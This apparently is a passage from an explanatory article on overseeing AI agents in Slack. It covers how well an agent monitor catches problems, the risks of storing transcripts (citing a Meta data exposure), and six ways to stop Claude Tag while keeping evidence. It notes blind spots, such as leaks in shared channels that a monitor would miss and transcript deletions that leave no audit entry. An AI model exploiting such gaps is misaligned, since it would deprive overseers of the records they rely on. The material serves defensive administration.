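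A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can investigate properly. It is also at most one alert per 10,000 sessions. At that rate, River would produce no more than about six alerts a month, though an agent with different work and rules could produce many more.

OpenAI says it can't yet measure with confidence how many problems the monitor misses in real use. The monitor caught every case that employees had reported separately, which is reassuring, but the cases that matter most are those that no employee noticed. Less than 0.1% of the traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, mostly in custom or local setups.

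The monitor also reads the models' reasoning, which Claude Tag's transcripts don't include. A company that built its own monitor from those transcripts would have less information.

Such a monitor may not flag some of the harms most specific to shared channels. If an engineer asks for a line from the payment log and the agent posts it, the session shows an agent doing what the user wanted. To detect the leak, the monitor would need information about who was in the channel and which of them had access to the log. Tarre doesn't mention such a check.

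### The records are sensitive too

A transcript contains whatever the agent read, so an archive of transcripts can hold payment records, legal advice and passwords from across the company. A large store of data like this can become exposed inside the company, as happened with employee data at Meta in June 2026.

Meta had been recording US employees' keystrokes, mouse clicks and screens to train AI models to use computers. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that anyone at Meta could access the data. According to an internal notice, the exposure covered 45,000 database tables. Documents described their contents as including "full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, people and performance data". Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed any of it.

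Quartz (2026) reports that Meta paused the programme after an employee filed a security complaint. More than 1,600 employees had signed a petition the month before, warning that the programme created a risk of this kind of breach. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told staff that the company had not followed the standards in its privacy review. Meta rated the exposure Sev 2, one level less serious than the forum incident in March.

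Meta collected this data for training, not to audit an agent, and its recordings captured far more than an agent's transcript would. But a company that stores transcripts faces the same problem of controlling who can search them. Anthropic warns that nothing masks credentials or personal data in transcripts from employees' own machines, and it describes no masking for Claude Tag's transcripts either. Claude Tag's transcripts also include messages from guests and from colleagues who never asked Claude for anything.

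Someone with access to the Compliance API may be able to read material from private channels they have never joined. A company should limit that access as strictly as it limits access to the most sensitive system its agents can read. OpenAI's monitor reduces this exposure somewhat, because people see only the sessions it flags.

Deleting old transcripts would also reduce the risk, but Anthropic keeps Claude Tag's transcripts indefinitely by default. On the Enterprise plan, an Owner can have inactive sessions deleted after a set period of at least 30 days. No channel or person can be exempted, so a company investigating one channel has to export that channel's transcripts before the period ends.

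Companies have no setting for deleting the transcript of a single thread. If someone pastes a customer's medical details into a thread with Claude, the company has to delete all of Claude's data for that channel or ask Anthropic for help.

### Stopping an agent without destroying the evidence

Anthropic documents six ways to stop Claude Tag, from asking it to be quiet to uninstalling the app, and they differ in what remains afterwards.

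| Action | What it does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Ask Claude to stay quiet in a thread | Stops replies there unless someone tags it | Its access, data and scheduled work |
| Remove Claude from a channel | Stops it reading and posting there | Transcripts, memory and routines, which come back into use if someone adds Claude again |
| Switch Claude off for a channel or workspace | Stops responses there, even if someone invites it back | Transcripts, memory and routines |
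| Remove the channel's scope (its own settings) | Deletes the channel's sessions, memory, routines and published pages | Possibly Claude itself, which can keep answering with access from the workspace |
| Delete an access bundle | Revokes its credentials everywhere | Transcripts, memory and routines |
| Uninstall the app | Removes Claude and deletes its data for the workspace | The organisation's bundles and all messages in Slack |

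Removing a channel's scope can erase the history while Claude keeps working in the channel, which may surprise administrators who expect it to shut Claude out. Anthropic tells administrators who want Claude to stop to remove it from the channel before removing the scope.

In an emergency, switching Claude off in the affected channel is a better first step than uninstalling the app, which deletes the transcripts the company needs to find out what happened. Switching Claude off deletes nothing, and an ordinary member can't reverse it. The administrator can then delete the bundle. A running session may keep a deleted credential for a short time, so someone should also cancel the key in the connected service. Once the investigators have exported the transcripts, the company can decide what to delete.

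After an administrator switches Claude off, existing threads and routines may keep running in channels shared across several workspaces in a large Slack installation. Automatic deletion of old sessions also continues, so evidence can disappear during an investigation.

Some transcript deletions leave no entry in Anthropic's audit log. The log records when an administrator disconnects a workspace or removes a channel's scope, but not when someone uninstalls the app or deletes a channel in Slack, even though both delete transcripts. A person with permission to delete channels could therefore destroy Claude's record of what happened in one without leaving an entry in Anthropic's log. Investigators would then have to rely on records from Slack and the connected services. Automatic deletion leaves no entry either, so a missing transcript isn't evidence of a cover-up.

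Other vendors describe similar controls in less detail. Slack lets administrators centrally revoke the per-person tokens that Slackbot uses to reach outside tools. OpenAI lets them unpublish or delete a workspace agent, but its overview doesn't explain what happens to a run already in progress. OpenAI advises companies to settle their approval, rollback and incident-response plans before they widely deploy agents that can change other systems.

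Stopping an agent doesn't undo its work. Its pull requests stay open, and its wrong answers stay in Slack, where Anthropic can't remove them once the company has uninstalled the app. Someone has to close the pull requests, correct or delete the answers, and tell anyone who may have acted on them.
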